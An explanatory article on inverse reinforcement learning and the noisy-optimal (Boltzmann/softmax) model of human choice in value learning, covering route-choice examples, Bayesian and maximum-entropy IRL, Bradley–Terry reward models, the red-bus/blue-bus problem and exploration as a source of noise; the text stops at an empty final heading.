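# Modelling people as noisy reward maximisers in value learning

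## Inferring what people want from what they do

Value learning is the attempt to work out what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. Researchers turned to it because people find it hard to write down what they want in a form that a machine can optimise. Someone programming a car to drive well would have to list everything a good driver attends to and weight each item. They would have to decide, for example, how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, as Jordan Alexander remarks in *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018). It looks easier to infer the weights by watching good drivers.

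The main technique for inferring what people want from their behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It uses observed behaviour and an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour to infer a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how much the person wants it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Most later versions assume that the person maximises a fixed reward function and errs only at random. People do not behave quite like that, and how much the difference matters depends on what the AI system does with the inferred reward.

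### A driver choosing a route

The vocabulary comes from the theory of planning and can be illustrated with a commuter driving home. Her *state* is everything about her situation that affects what happens next, here mostly the stretch of road she is on. Her *actions* are the turns she can take at the next junction. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Turning left always puts her on the left-hand street, while joining the motorway puts her on a clear road most days and in a jam on the others. Together with a reward function, these make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a decision that unfolds in steps. A *policy* is a rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

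Suppose she cares only about time, so that each minute on the road has a reward of −1. The back road always takes 30 minutes. The motorway takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 50 on the fifth. To compare them she needs the *expected value* of each, which is the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The motorway comes to 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−50) = −26, and the back road to −30. Her best policy is the motorway, even though it will make her late one day in five. (An observer who saw her only on a bad day might think she had chosen badly. She hadn't.)

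Longer decisions need one more ingredient. *Discounting* multiplies a reward that lies $t$ steps in the future by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29 today. For a drive home one can set $\gamma$ to 1 and forget about it; for saving or studying it matters a great deal. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and acting as well as possible from then on, is

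$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

where $R$ is the reward function and $T$ the transition function. In words: the reward now, plus the discounted average of the best she can do from wherever she ends up. Planning means starting from $R$ and $T$ and finding the policy that picks the action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state.

### The problem in reverse

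Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a person's reward function $R$ from their behaviour. The observer knows the states, the actions and the transition function, and has a record of what the person did.

Many reward functions fit any given behaviour, a problem central to Ng and Russell's paper. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates with rules of thumb, such as preferring the reward under which the observed policy most outperforms the alternatives. These rules give a unique answer, but they reflect the analyst's preferences about reward functions and provide no information about the person being observed.

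In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping all the candidates and giving each a probability. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(R) \times P(\text{actions} \mid R).$$

The term on the left is the *posterior*, which is how plausible a reward function is after the observer has seen the behaviour. $P(R)$ is the *prior*, which is how plausible it was before. The prior can include background knowledge, such as that in a navigation problem most places are worth little and a few destinations are worth a lot. An AI system that has to act while still uncertain about the reward can plan for the average reward under the posterior, and Ramachandran and Amir proved that the resulting policy has the smallest expected loss.

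The remaining term is the probability that a person with reward function $R$ would have done what the observer saw. This is the human model, which links a person's reward function to her behaviour. The analyst has to assume this link because it cannot be read from the record of her actions.

The commuter example shows how much depends on this. Suppose there are two candidate reward functions. In the first, only time counts. The second also includes a dislike of motorways, which lowers the motorway's reward by 8 per trip, to −34, and makes the back road the better choice. The observer initially believes that one driver in five dislikes motorways, and then one morning sees the commuter take the back road.

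| Assumed way of choosing | Chance of the back road if only time counts | Chance of the back road if she dislikes motorways | Posterior probability of the dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better route | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Takes the better route nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Wrongly believes the motorway is shut | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

Every row has the same observation and the same prior, but the conclusions range from certainty to no change in belief. More data will not settle which row is right. If she believes the motorway is shut but the observer uses the second row, a second morning on the back road raises the posterior to 0.95. Each further morning makes the observer more confident of a dislike she may not have.

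The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give a more everyday example of the same mistake. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the human model assumes that people know everything about the world, it implies that she knew the café was closed and wanted something else, perhaps the walk.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that inferring a reward function from a policy requires an assumption about how the two are related. They add that most IRL algorithms use one of three standard assumptions (optimality, Boltzmann rationality or causal entropy maximisation), all of which treat the person as optimal, give or take some noise. Ramachandran and Amir's version is typical. Their expert tries to maximise total reward, does not explore, follows the same policy regardless of what has happened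 earlier, and is more likely to take an action the higher its $Q^*$. They also tested the method on two imperfect experts, one that had not finished learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. It recovered rewards better than the earlier algorithm did, though both experts were programs acting on randomly generated problems.

Economists have a parallel field, dynamic discrete choice, which infers preferences from sequences of decisions such as when to replace a car. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields use the same decision process and have arrived at the same formula for choice probabilities, the softmax, but interpret its randomness differently. In the economists' models, people make no mistakes, and their choices look random only because they depend partly on things the analyst cannot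 see.

The survey also gives an example of inferring beliefs from behaviour when the reward is known. Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied what professional tennis players believe about their serves. They assumed a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then inferred the beliefs from where the players served. This works because hardly anyone doubts that the server wants to win. Outside sport, an observer is usually unsure both what people want and what they believe, and has to assume something about one to learn about the other.

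### Copying a person and improving on one

*Imitation learning* avoids the need to infer a reward. It trains a system on pairs of states and actions until the system does what the person would do, and it needs no theory of why she does it. Inferring the reward is therefore worthwhile only if it offers something that copying doesn't.

One reason to infer a reward function rather than a policy is that it transfers better to new settings. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient). A policy for driving to the airport doesn't help someone going to the beach, but a reward function that captures how a driver trades time against hills and bad surfaces applies to both trips. A team at Google used this property in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Their states were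 about 200 million road segments, and their actions were turns. They learned rewards for the segments and reused them for every destination. A table of policies would have needed separate entries for each destination, which multiplies its size by the number of states.

Transfer matters most where there is no behaviour to copy. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour gives almost no guide to what Danes would do under a low tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would do under different taxes. Gillingham and colleagues concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such a forecast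 depends on how accurate the inferred preferences are, and Rawat and Rust warn that reward functions which fit present behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the environment changes.

One might also want the AI system to do better than the person. This is much harder than transfer, and some of the best-known results do not attempt it. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. This guarantee is very useful for anyone who wants a machine as good as the expert, but it does not ensure that the machine avoids the expert's mistakes.

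Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a system can't learn to act better than a person just by predicting her more accurately. The usual way to improve a machine learning model is to make its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a driver who sometimes misses her motorway exit would miss it exactly as often as she does. To do better, the system needs an account of which of her actions were mistakes, which determines what behaviour it should drop and what it should keep. Predictive accuracy doesn't help in choosing this account, because a missed exit is equally predictable whether it is treated as a mistake or as a preference for the detour. Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is the extreme version, in which the observer already knows everything the person would do in any situation and still has to find out what she wants.

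A system that recommends a route a driver doesn't take assumes that she overlooked it. This is an implicit model of her mistakes, even if nobody wrote it down. The assumption may be correct, because a machine with the right reward function can search harder than she does and find routes that never occurred to her. But if she avoids a street because it runs past her former husband's house, and the reward function omits this, a route along that street is worse for her than the one she drives now.

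*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports relative gains in route accuracy of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers over a hand-designed scoring of routes. For cars worldwide, accuracy rose from about 43% of trips to about 50%. A route counted as accurate only if it exactly matched the one the traveller took, so the gain shows that the system predicted travellers' choices better, but not whether those choices were good. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some of what the system learned as preference may have been compliance with the app's earlier suggestions.

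### Parking a car and designing a city

A crude model of human error is good enough for some tasks. Steinhardt and Evans use the example of an expert parking a car. Instruments can record the car's position and every movement of the wheel and pedals, and a simulator can serve as the transition function, so the observer has the inputs the mathematics requires. The driver knows what she is trying to do, sees within a minute whether it worked, and has done it many times, so her remaining errors are probably small and fairly random. Christiano puts driving from one place to another in this class, but not designing a city, running a company or setting policy.

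A city planner's decisions play out over decades, and no trustworthy simulator exists for them. Nobody is as expert at city design as a commuter is at parking. Suppose a city builds a ring road and traffic gets worse. Perhaps the planners trusted a bad forecast, gave in to the most persistent developer, or cared more about construction jobs than about traffic. Each explanation implies different wants, and we can't distinguish between them using a model of people that treats all error as random noise.

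Most records of human life are videos, books and logs, which are not divided into states and actions, and dividing them up takes judgement. Steinhardt and Evans imagine footage of two pilots in which someone attacks one of them and he hits back by reflex. Anyone who runs an off-the-shelf action classifier over the film is deciding, perhaps without realising it, whether the blow is an action that tells us about his values. Online records are tidier but have predictable gaps. A log will show a student reading Wikipedia most evenings but will probably miss the exam she was reading for.

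The broad tasks drew AI safety researchers to IRL. Steinhardt and Evans describe a proposal, which they associate chiefly with Russell, that artificial agents much more powerful than any person would learn human values through IRL and then act on them across a far wider range of affairs. In August 2026, the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust knew of was still the one that recommends routes.

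## The noisy-optimal model of a person

Most of value learning uses some version of a human model that lets the person take any action but makes better actions exponentially more likely. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, she takes that action with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}.$$

The probability that the person takes an action is the exponential of β times that action's value, divided by the sum of the same term over all the actions open to her. Value learning researchers call this the noisy-optimal model, or Boltzmann rationality, after Boltzmann's formula for how particles spread over energy levels, which has the same form. Economists call it the multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers call it the softmax.

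The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity she always takes the best action. With only two actions the formula reduces to $1/(1+e^{-\beta \times \text{gap}})$, where the gap is the difference in value between them. The chance that she picks the better one is then:

| | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
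| β = 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| β = 2 | 73% | 88% | 98.2% |
| β = 5 | 92% | 99.3% | 99.995% |

The commuter who takes the better route nine times in ten fits this formula. Her two routes differ by 4 minutes on average, and a β of 0.55 gives her a 90% chance of taking the quicker one.

### Caring a lot and choosing carefully

The same percentages recur along the diagonals of the table because choices depend only on the product of β and the gap. Someone with β = 2 and a gap of 0.5 behaves like someone with β = 1 and a gap of 1. The commuter's β of 0.55 also depends partly on the unit of time. If the observer measures her time in hours instead of minutes, the gap becomes a fifteenth of an hour and β rises to 33, but her behaviour stays the same.

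Rawat and Rust write the relation in a form that shows how much an observer can learn. In the notation used here, it is

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\big).$$

Adding 100 to every value does not change the choice probabilities, so an observer can infer only differences in value multiplied by β. Someone who watched the commuter every morning for a lifetime could estimate this product, 2.2, very precisely, but still could not tell whether she cares a lot about time and chooses sloppily or cares a little and chooses carefully.

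Researchers often set β by hand. In her 2019 slides *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, the roboticist Anca Dragan calls it a "hacky hyperparameter" and proposes inferring it together with the reward. That can work only if something else fixes the scale of the reward. For example, a robot might consider a handful of places a person could be walking to and already know the penalty for each step. If none of the destinations explains her path, the inferred β falls. Dragan recommends treating a low β as a reason to doubt the model rather than as a discovery about the person. A robot that does so becomes less sure where she will go next and can keep further away from her.

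Holding β constant when it varies distorts the inferred reward. Suppose someone picks her favourite lunch over the alternative 88% of the time when rested and 73% when tired. With β fixed at 1, the observer infers a reward gap between the two lunches of 2 when she is rested and 1 when she is tired, as if tiredness had halved her preference for her favourite.

### Whole routes instead of single turns

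The formula above applies to one action at a time. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions such as a drive from start to finish:

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(R(\zeta))}{\sum_{\zeta'} \exp(R(\zeta'))}.$$

Here $R(\zeta)$ is the total reward along trajectory $\zeta$, and the sum is over all the trajectories the person could have taken. Ziebart and colleagues include β in the scale of the reward, so it doesn't appear separately.

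The trajectory formula and the step-by-step formula can assign different probabilities to the same person's choices. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths from A to B, two of which begin on the same road. A driver who chooses turn by turn faces two equally good roads at A and, if she takes the shared one, two more at the fork. The separate path therefore gets 50% and the others 25% each, whereas the trajectory formula gives each path a third. Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven split as a defect. Under the step-by-step formula, equally good routes can have different probabilities, the best route may not be the most likely, and the probabilities change for the return trip from B to A.

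They compared the two models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On routes held back from training, the trajectory model's likeliest path overlapped with the driver's actual path for 78.8% of the distance, and the step-by-step model's for 77.3%. The fastest route overlapped for 72.4%. The choice of softmax therefore made little difference to predicting a single best route. The trajectory model was clearly better at assigning probabilities, as the average log probability of the real routes was −6.85 under it and −7.91 under the step-by-step model.

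The step-by-step formula can reproduce the trajectory model's even split if $Q$ is defined differently. The usual $Q^*$ assumes that a driver may slip at this junction but will drive perfectly from the next one onwards, which is an odd assumption to make about anyone. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also describe a self-consistent version, which computes the value of an action on the assumption that her later choices will be just as noisy. A third definition reproduces the trajectory model by valuing a state at $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a \exp(\beta Q(s,a))$. With β = 1 and two equally good ways on, the state is worth 0.69 more than either way on alone, which doubles the odds of the shared road at A and gives each path a probability of one third.

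Rawat and Rust show that the economists' models contain the same bonus, which has a natural meaning there. A driver with two routes ahead is more likely than a driver with one to have a route that suits her today for reasons the analyst can't see.

Random outcomes cause a separate problem for the 2008 trajectory model. Suppose the motorway takes 80 minutes on a bad day instead of 50. It now averages 32 minutes, so the 30-minute back road is better, and at β = 0.1 the step-by-step formula gives the commuter a 45% chance of choosing the motorway. Ziebart and colleagues instead used an approximation that weights each outcome by its probability times the exponential of its reward. This raises the chance to 69%, because the exponential makes the quick days count for far more than the bad ones. Rawat and Rust describe this as a risk-seeking bias. Ziebart and other colleagues removed it in 2010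 by measuring only the randomness in the person's own choices, not in the traffic.

### Comparing two options

The simplest version of the softmax has two options and one choice between them. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model, and it is the standard link between human judgements and the reward models that developers use to train language models. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these training methods, define it as follows. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the rater prefers $y_1$ with probability

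$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

This is the two-action softmax with β set to 1. Training adjusts the reward model $r$ to make the raters' recorded judgements as probable as possible. If raters prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is 1. (The symbol β usually means something else in this literature, namely the strength of a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.)

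The raters' inconsistency sets the scale of the reward. Adding 10 to every reward leaves every prediction unchanged, but doubling every reward turns a 73% preference into an 88% one. Raheja and Pochhi call the reward "scale-free" because only differences matter, which is a little imprecise.

Bradley–Terry also predicts the results of comparisons nobody has collected. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each reward gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and raters should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Plackett–Luce extends the model to rankings of several responses by applying the softmax repeatedly, first to pick the top response, then to pick the next from those that remain. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, raters should give the correct order 49% of the time.

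Dragan writes more kinds of behaviour in this form. A person who pushes a robot's arm aside chooses the robot's motion with the push over the same motion without it. A person who hits the stop button chooses stopping over whatever the robot was about to do. The options differ from case to case, but the formula is the same. This makes it easy for a robot to combine different kinds of evidence, but it also means an error in the formula affects every case.

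### Where the exponential comes from

Analysts can use the formula without any theory of choice behind it. McFadden (1976) made this point in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of choice models, and added the word "misused" in brackets. The formula has at least four derivations, which make quite different assumptions about the person.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from the axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Stata software manual *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation* illustrates it with people who are twice as likely to drive as to walk. If a new bus service takes a quarter of the trips, the axiom requires that 50% of trips be by car and 25% on foot, which keeps the ratio at two to one.

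University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes, derives the softmax from the axiom. One option serves as a benchmark, and each option's weight is its odds against that benchmark. Because the odds between two options are the same on every menu, the chance of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of the weights on the menu. Writing each weight as the exponential of its logarithm turns this formula into the softmax. This step only changes the notation, since any positive number can be written as an exponential. The axiom doesn't imply that the logarithm is β times a reward, so anyone who uses the formula to infer what a person wants has to add that assumption.

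*Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972), a working paper that appeared in print in 1974, takes an approach known as random utility, which starts from the economists' view that people make no mistakes. Each option has a value that the analyst can model, plus an extra term that only the person choosing knows about, and she takes the option with the highest total. If the extra terms are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side), her choices follow the softmax exactly, and β is one divided by the distribution's scale. For the commuter, a β of 0.55 corresponds to hidden considerations with a standard deviation of about 2.3 minutes, perhaps a need for petrol or a wish to hear the end of a radio programme.

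Researchers assume a Gumbel distribution mostly for convenience. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive but explain that it gives a simple formula for the choice probabilities, whereas normally distributed terms would require heavy computation. According to the University of Chicago notes, McFadden proved that Luce's axioms and one further technical condition imply that the hidden terms follow this distribution.

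A derivation from maximum entropy models the observer's ignorance without assuming anything about what goes on in the person's head. Entropy, $-\sum_a P(a)\log P(a)$, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. In Dragan's slides, the problem is to find the distribution with the highest entropy among all those whose expected value falls short of the best possible value by ε. The constraint adds a term proportional to $Q$ to the logarithm of each probability, so the probabilities are proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, with β chosen to make the shortfall equal ε. With two actions and a gap of 1 between their values, a shortfall of 0.27 gives β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.12 gives β = 2. At a shortfall of 0.5 the person chooses at random, and at larger shortfalls β is negative, meaning the person favours the worse action.

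Ziebart and colleagues used the same principle but started from recorded behaviour. They required the model to match the average features of the observed routes, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The reward weights are the multipliers that enforce this match.

Someone who settles for "good enough" need not choose by softmax. Suppose she takes the first flat she sees that scores at least 8 out of 10. Faced with flats scoring 10, 9 and 1, she takes the 10 or the 9, whichever she views first, and never the 1. A softmax with the same average reward would favour the 10 over the 9 and would sometimes pick the 1. Maximum entropy is the right choice for an observer who knows only her average reward, but one who also knows that she stops at the first acceptable flat should use that knowledge.

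The remaining derivation treats noise as the result of economising on thought. Cundy and Filan describe a version by Ortega and Braun (2013), in which a person begins with some inclination $p_0(a)$ towards each action and spends effort to improve on it. When she trades reward against effort as well as possible, her choices follow

$$P(a) \propto p_0(a)\, \exp(\beta\, Q(a)),$$

where a higher β means that thinking is cheaper. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), reached a formula of the same shape by assuming that people pay for information about their options. In their model the starting probabilities depend on what the person believed before she looked.

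Her choices follow the ordinary softmax only when she starts out indifferent, and otherwise they can differ from it greatly. Suppose the commuter's first inclination is 80% towards the motorway and 20% towards the back road, and on a given morning the back road is better by 1, with β = 1. She takes it only 40% of the time. She is behaving as well as she can given the effort that thinking takes, but an observer who applies the ordinary softmax will conclude that she prefers the motorway.

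The exponential also depends on how one measures the cost of information. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) note that the logit comes from a cost based on Shannon's entropy, and prove that other cost measures can produce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model. Rawat and Rust add that Matějka and McKay's result covers a single decision. Extending it to a sequence would require tracking how the person's beliefs change as she learns.

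The derivations have conflicting implications for how an AI system should help. Suppose the commuter takes the back road on a day when the observer's estimates favour the motorway. In McFadden's account, she had a good reason that the observer couldn't see, and the system should leave her alone. In Ortega and Braun's account, she didn't find it worth thinking harder, and she might welcome a hint from a system that can think with less effort. (She may also be trying the back road to find out how long it takes, a possibility that a later section discusses.) The formula gives her choice the same probability in every case, so the system can't use it to decide whether to offer a hint.

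### What an observer assumes by using it

Anyone who applies the plain formula to a person accepts four claims about her, whichever derivation they prefer.

1. She has a stable reward function that doesn't depend on how someone presents the options. A yoghurt labelled "95% fat-free" has the same reward as the same yoghurt labelled "5% fat".
2. Her best action is her likeliest action. With enough observations, the observer can rank her options simply by counting how often she picks each one. If she usually does something that she would be better off not doing, the ranking comes out wrong.
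3. Costlier errors are rarer. At β = 1 she makes an error that costs 1 unit of reward 27% of the time and an error that costs 5 units 0.7% of the time. If she orders the worse of two sandwiches one time in four, and the worse of two pension plans would cost her a thousand times as much, the formula implies that she will essentially never pick the wrong pension.
4. Her errors on different occasions are independent. The observer therefore multiplies the probabilities of separate choices together. After five mornings on the back road, an observer who assumes that the commuter takes the better route nine times in ten puts the odds that she dislikes motorways at nearly 15,000 to 1, even if all five trips come from one false belief that the motorway is shut.

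A single table of choice frequencies can't contradict the noisy-optimal model if the observer is free to pick any reward function. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability fits perfectly, whatever the person does. Testing the model therefore requires constraining the reward. For instance, an experimenter can pay people known sums of money, or change the wording or the available options and require the same reward function to explain the choices before and after.

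### The red bus and the blue bus

The formula can make implausible predictions when a near-duplicate option is added. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in 1960 as an objection to Luce's axiom. In the usual version, a traveller likes driving and taking the red bus equally and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. All three options have the same value, so the softmax gives each a third, and the traveller's chance of driving falls from 50% to 33%. With nine colours of bus, it would fall to 10%. Raising β does not help, because it only magnifies differences in value, and here there are none.

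Anyone would expect the traveller to go on driving half the time and to take whichever bus comes first on the other days. (Cundy and Filan list this among the ways that the softmax violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is the other way round: the softmax satisfies that property, and the property gives the wrong answer here.)

This causes errors in value learning, where the observer uses the formula to infer rewards from choices. Suppose the observer sees the traveller drive 50% of the time and take each bus 25% of the time. At β = 1, the best-fitting reward for the car is 0.69 higher than for either bus. Before the blue bus was added, the car and the original bus had equal best-fitting rewards, so the observer now infers a preference for driving only because a second bus, in a different colour, became available.

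The obvious fix is to group similar options. In a *nested logit* the traveller in effect chooses first between car and bus and then between buses, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how different the options within a group are. In the example, the bus group has a weight of $2^\lambda$ against the car's weight of 1. At λ = 1 the buses count as fully distinct and the car's probability is a third, as before. At λ = 0.5 it is 41%, and as λ approaches 0 it rises back towards a half.

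Other repairs allow the hidden terms in random utility to be correlated, since whatever makes the red bus attractive on a rainy morning also makes the blue one attractive. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model without it that also allows tastes to differ between people. Small (1984) modelled choices among ordered options where neighbours are similar, such as departure times of 8:00, 8:05 and 8:10. His model belongs to a class that McFadden had introduced, so it still describes someone who maximises utility. When the correlations are weak, ordinary logit software can estimate the model approximately and test whether the independence property fails. Matějka and McKay's formula can also handle the buses, because the two buses can split the starting probability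 that the red bus had alone.

These repairs answer Debreu's objection, but they need somebody to say which options resemble each other, which is easy for the buses but harder for the three paths from A to B. Ziebart and colleagues treated the 50/25/25 split as the mistake and a third each as correct. They may well be right if the two paths that share a road run through different parts of town. But if those two paths separate only for the last hundred metres, they are much more like a red bus and a blue bus, and the uneven split is the sensible one.

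Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid the difficulty, since a rater who sees two responses at a time never faces a menu with a duplicate added. The difficulty is common in demonstrations of movement. Suppose an analyst lists a thousand slightly different ways to pass a cup on the left and ten ways to pass it on the right, all equally good. The softmax over trajectories predicts that a person will go left 99% of the time. If she actually goes left half the time, the observer will infer a strong preference for the right, worth 4.6 units of reward at β = 1, solely because of how the analyst drew up the list.

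## Exploration, learning and error as sources of noise

The noisy-optimal model uses one number, β, to account for every reason a person might not take the highest-value action. When the commuter unexpectedly takes the back road, there are at least five possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

| Source of the noise | Why she took the back road | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
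| A slip | She meant to join the motorway and missed the turn | Pointing out the missed turn |
| Random exploration | She varies her route now and then, with no particular road in mind | Travel times for roads she hasn't tried |
| Deliberate exploration | She wanted to find out how long the back road takes | Telling her how long it takes |
| Imprecise computation | She weighed up the two routes in her head and got it wrong | Doing the sum for her |
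| An unrecorded factor | She needed petrol, and the only station is on the back road | Nothing |

A low β means the model leaves much of her behaviour unexplained, but it doesn't show which row applies. Psychologists have the same difficulty. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of how learning under uncertainty develops with age, notes that researchers have historically treated this parameter as a measure of exploration. The parameter could also reflect decision noise, which is sometimes hard to distinguish from exploration.

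### Slips

The usual model of a slip is *ε-greedy* noise. With probability ε the person takes an action at random, and otherwise she takes the best one. When there are two actions, a random pick is right half the time, so she errs at a rate of ε/2 whatever the error costs. Under the softmax, costlier errors are rarer. The two models can agree exactly about one kind of choice and disagree wildly about others:

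| Cost of the error | Error rate under softmax, β = 1 | Error rate under ε-greedy, ε = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 27% |

An observer who mistakes slips for softmax noise will underestimate strong preferences. Suppose someone means to tap "Work" on her phone's map every morning but hits "Home" one time in fifty. At β = 1, the best-fitting reward gap between the two destinations is 3.9, whether the mistake would mildly annoy her or get her fired. If all her errors are slips, the observer can infer from her choices which option she prefers, but not how strongly.

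Real choices show some of each pattern. The review *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic experiment in which people accepted or declined bets on beating a given poker hand at dice. Their choices were less consistent when the two options were closer in expected value, as the softmax predicts. When people face the same pair of similarly valued gambles twice, they reverse their choice about 25% of the time.

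Reversals are much rarer when one gamble is better on every count. For example, a gamble with a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 is better than one with a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. For pairs like this, one study found inconsistent choices 2.39% of the time and another 5.48%. If all those reversals came from independent slips, ε would be between about 2% and 6%. Slips therefore seem to happen, but too rarely to explain most of the inconsistency in choices between gambles.

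### Trying an option to find out what it pays

Exploration can be the best choice and still look like a mistake. Suppose a person has ten rounds left to choose between two options. Option A always pays 5. Option B pays either 0 every time or 8 every time, with equal probability, and she can only find out which by trying it. Always choosing A earns 50. If she tries B and it pays 8, she stays with it and earns 80. If it pays 0, she switches to A for the other nine rounds and earns 45. Trying B earns 62.5 on average, so someone who cares only about the payoff should try it.

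An observer who ignores the remaining rounds compares A's 5 with B's average of 4 and concludes that she picked the worse option. At β = 1 the noisy-optimal model gives that choice a 27% chance, so the observer may treat it as an error. If she opens every new game this way, the best-fitting explanation is that she likes B for its own sake, enough to outweigh the difference of 1. Both explanations lead to bad help. A system that "corrects" her by keeping her on A for all ten rounds leaves her with 12.5 less reward on average. A system that has concluded she likes B will choose it for her even in a game with only one round left, when she can't use what she learns about B and gets 1 less on average.

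The softmax can handle this case if $Q$ includes the value of what she learns. Trying B now is then worth 62.5. Choosing A now is worth 61 (not 50, because she can still try B in the next round), and at β = 1 she tries B first 82% of the time. But to compute these values, the observer has to know that she gave B even odds and expected ten rounds, which makes her knowledge part of the state. Ramachandran and Amir avoided the problem by assuming an expert who does not explore.

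Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, note that nobody can compute the best way to explore in most realistic problems, and describe shortcuts that people might use instead. One is *directed exploration*, which adds a bonus to the option the person knows less about. Another is *random exploration*, which makes choices noisier, so that she occasionally tries options she would otherwise ignore. With the right amount of noise, random exploration can come close to the best possible performance.

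### One choice left, or six

In 2014 Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the Horizon Task, which measures both kinds of exploration. People choose between two slot machines, which psychologists call *bandits*. Each machine has its own average payoff, and individual payoffs vary around it with a standard deviation of 8 points, according to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, which used the same task. For the first four plays of each game, the experimenter tells participants which machine to use. They then have either one free choice or six.

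The analysis uses only the first free choice. At that point the participant has seen the same kind of evidence in short and long games, which differ only in how much use she can still make of what she learns. In some games she has seen one machine once and the other three times. If she chooses the less familiar machine more often in long games than in short ones, that is a sign of directed exploration. In the other games she has seen each machine twice, so neither offers more information. If she chooses the machine with the lower average more often in long games, when six choices remain, that is a sign of random exploration.

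Wilson and colleagues found both effects, and Wang and Wilson found them again in 65 people. Their model of the first free choice is

$$\Delta Q = \Delta R + A\,\Delta I + b + n,$$

where $\Delta R$ is the difference in the average payoffs seen so far and $\Delta I$ records which machine would be more informative. $A$ is the size of the information bonus, $b$ is a liking for one side of the screen and $n$ is noise. The participant picks the right-hand machine if $\Delta Q$ is positive. Since $n$ follows a logistic distribution, this is the two-option softmax with two extra terms, and more noise means a lower β. Both $A$ and the noise were larger in the long games.

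Treating β as a trait of the person is a problem because the same participant, playing the same machines in the same sitting, has a lower β when more choices remain. An observer whose model lacks the information bonus will also mistake an interest in the less familiar machine for a preference for that machine.

Directed and random exploration also appear to be separate processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* reports that magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain affected only directed exploration.

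### An ex at the restaurant

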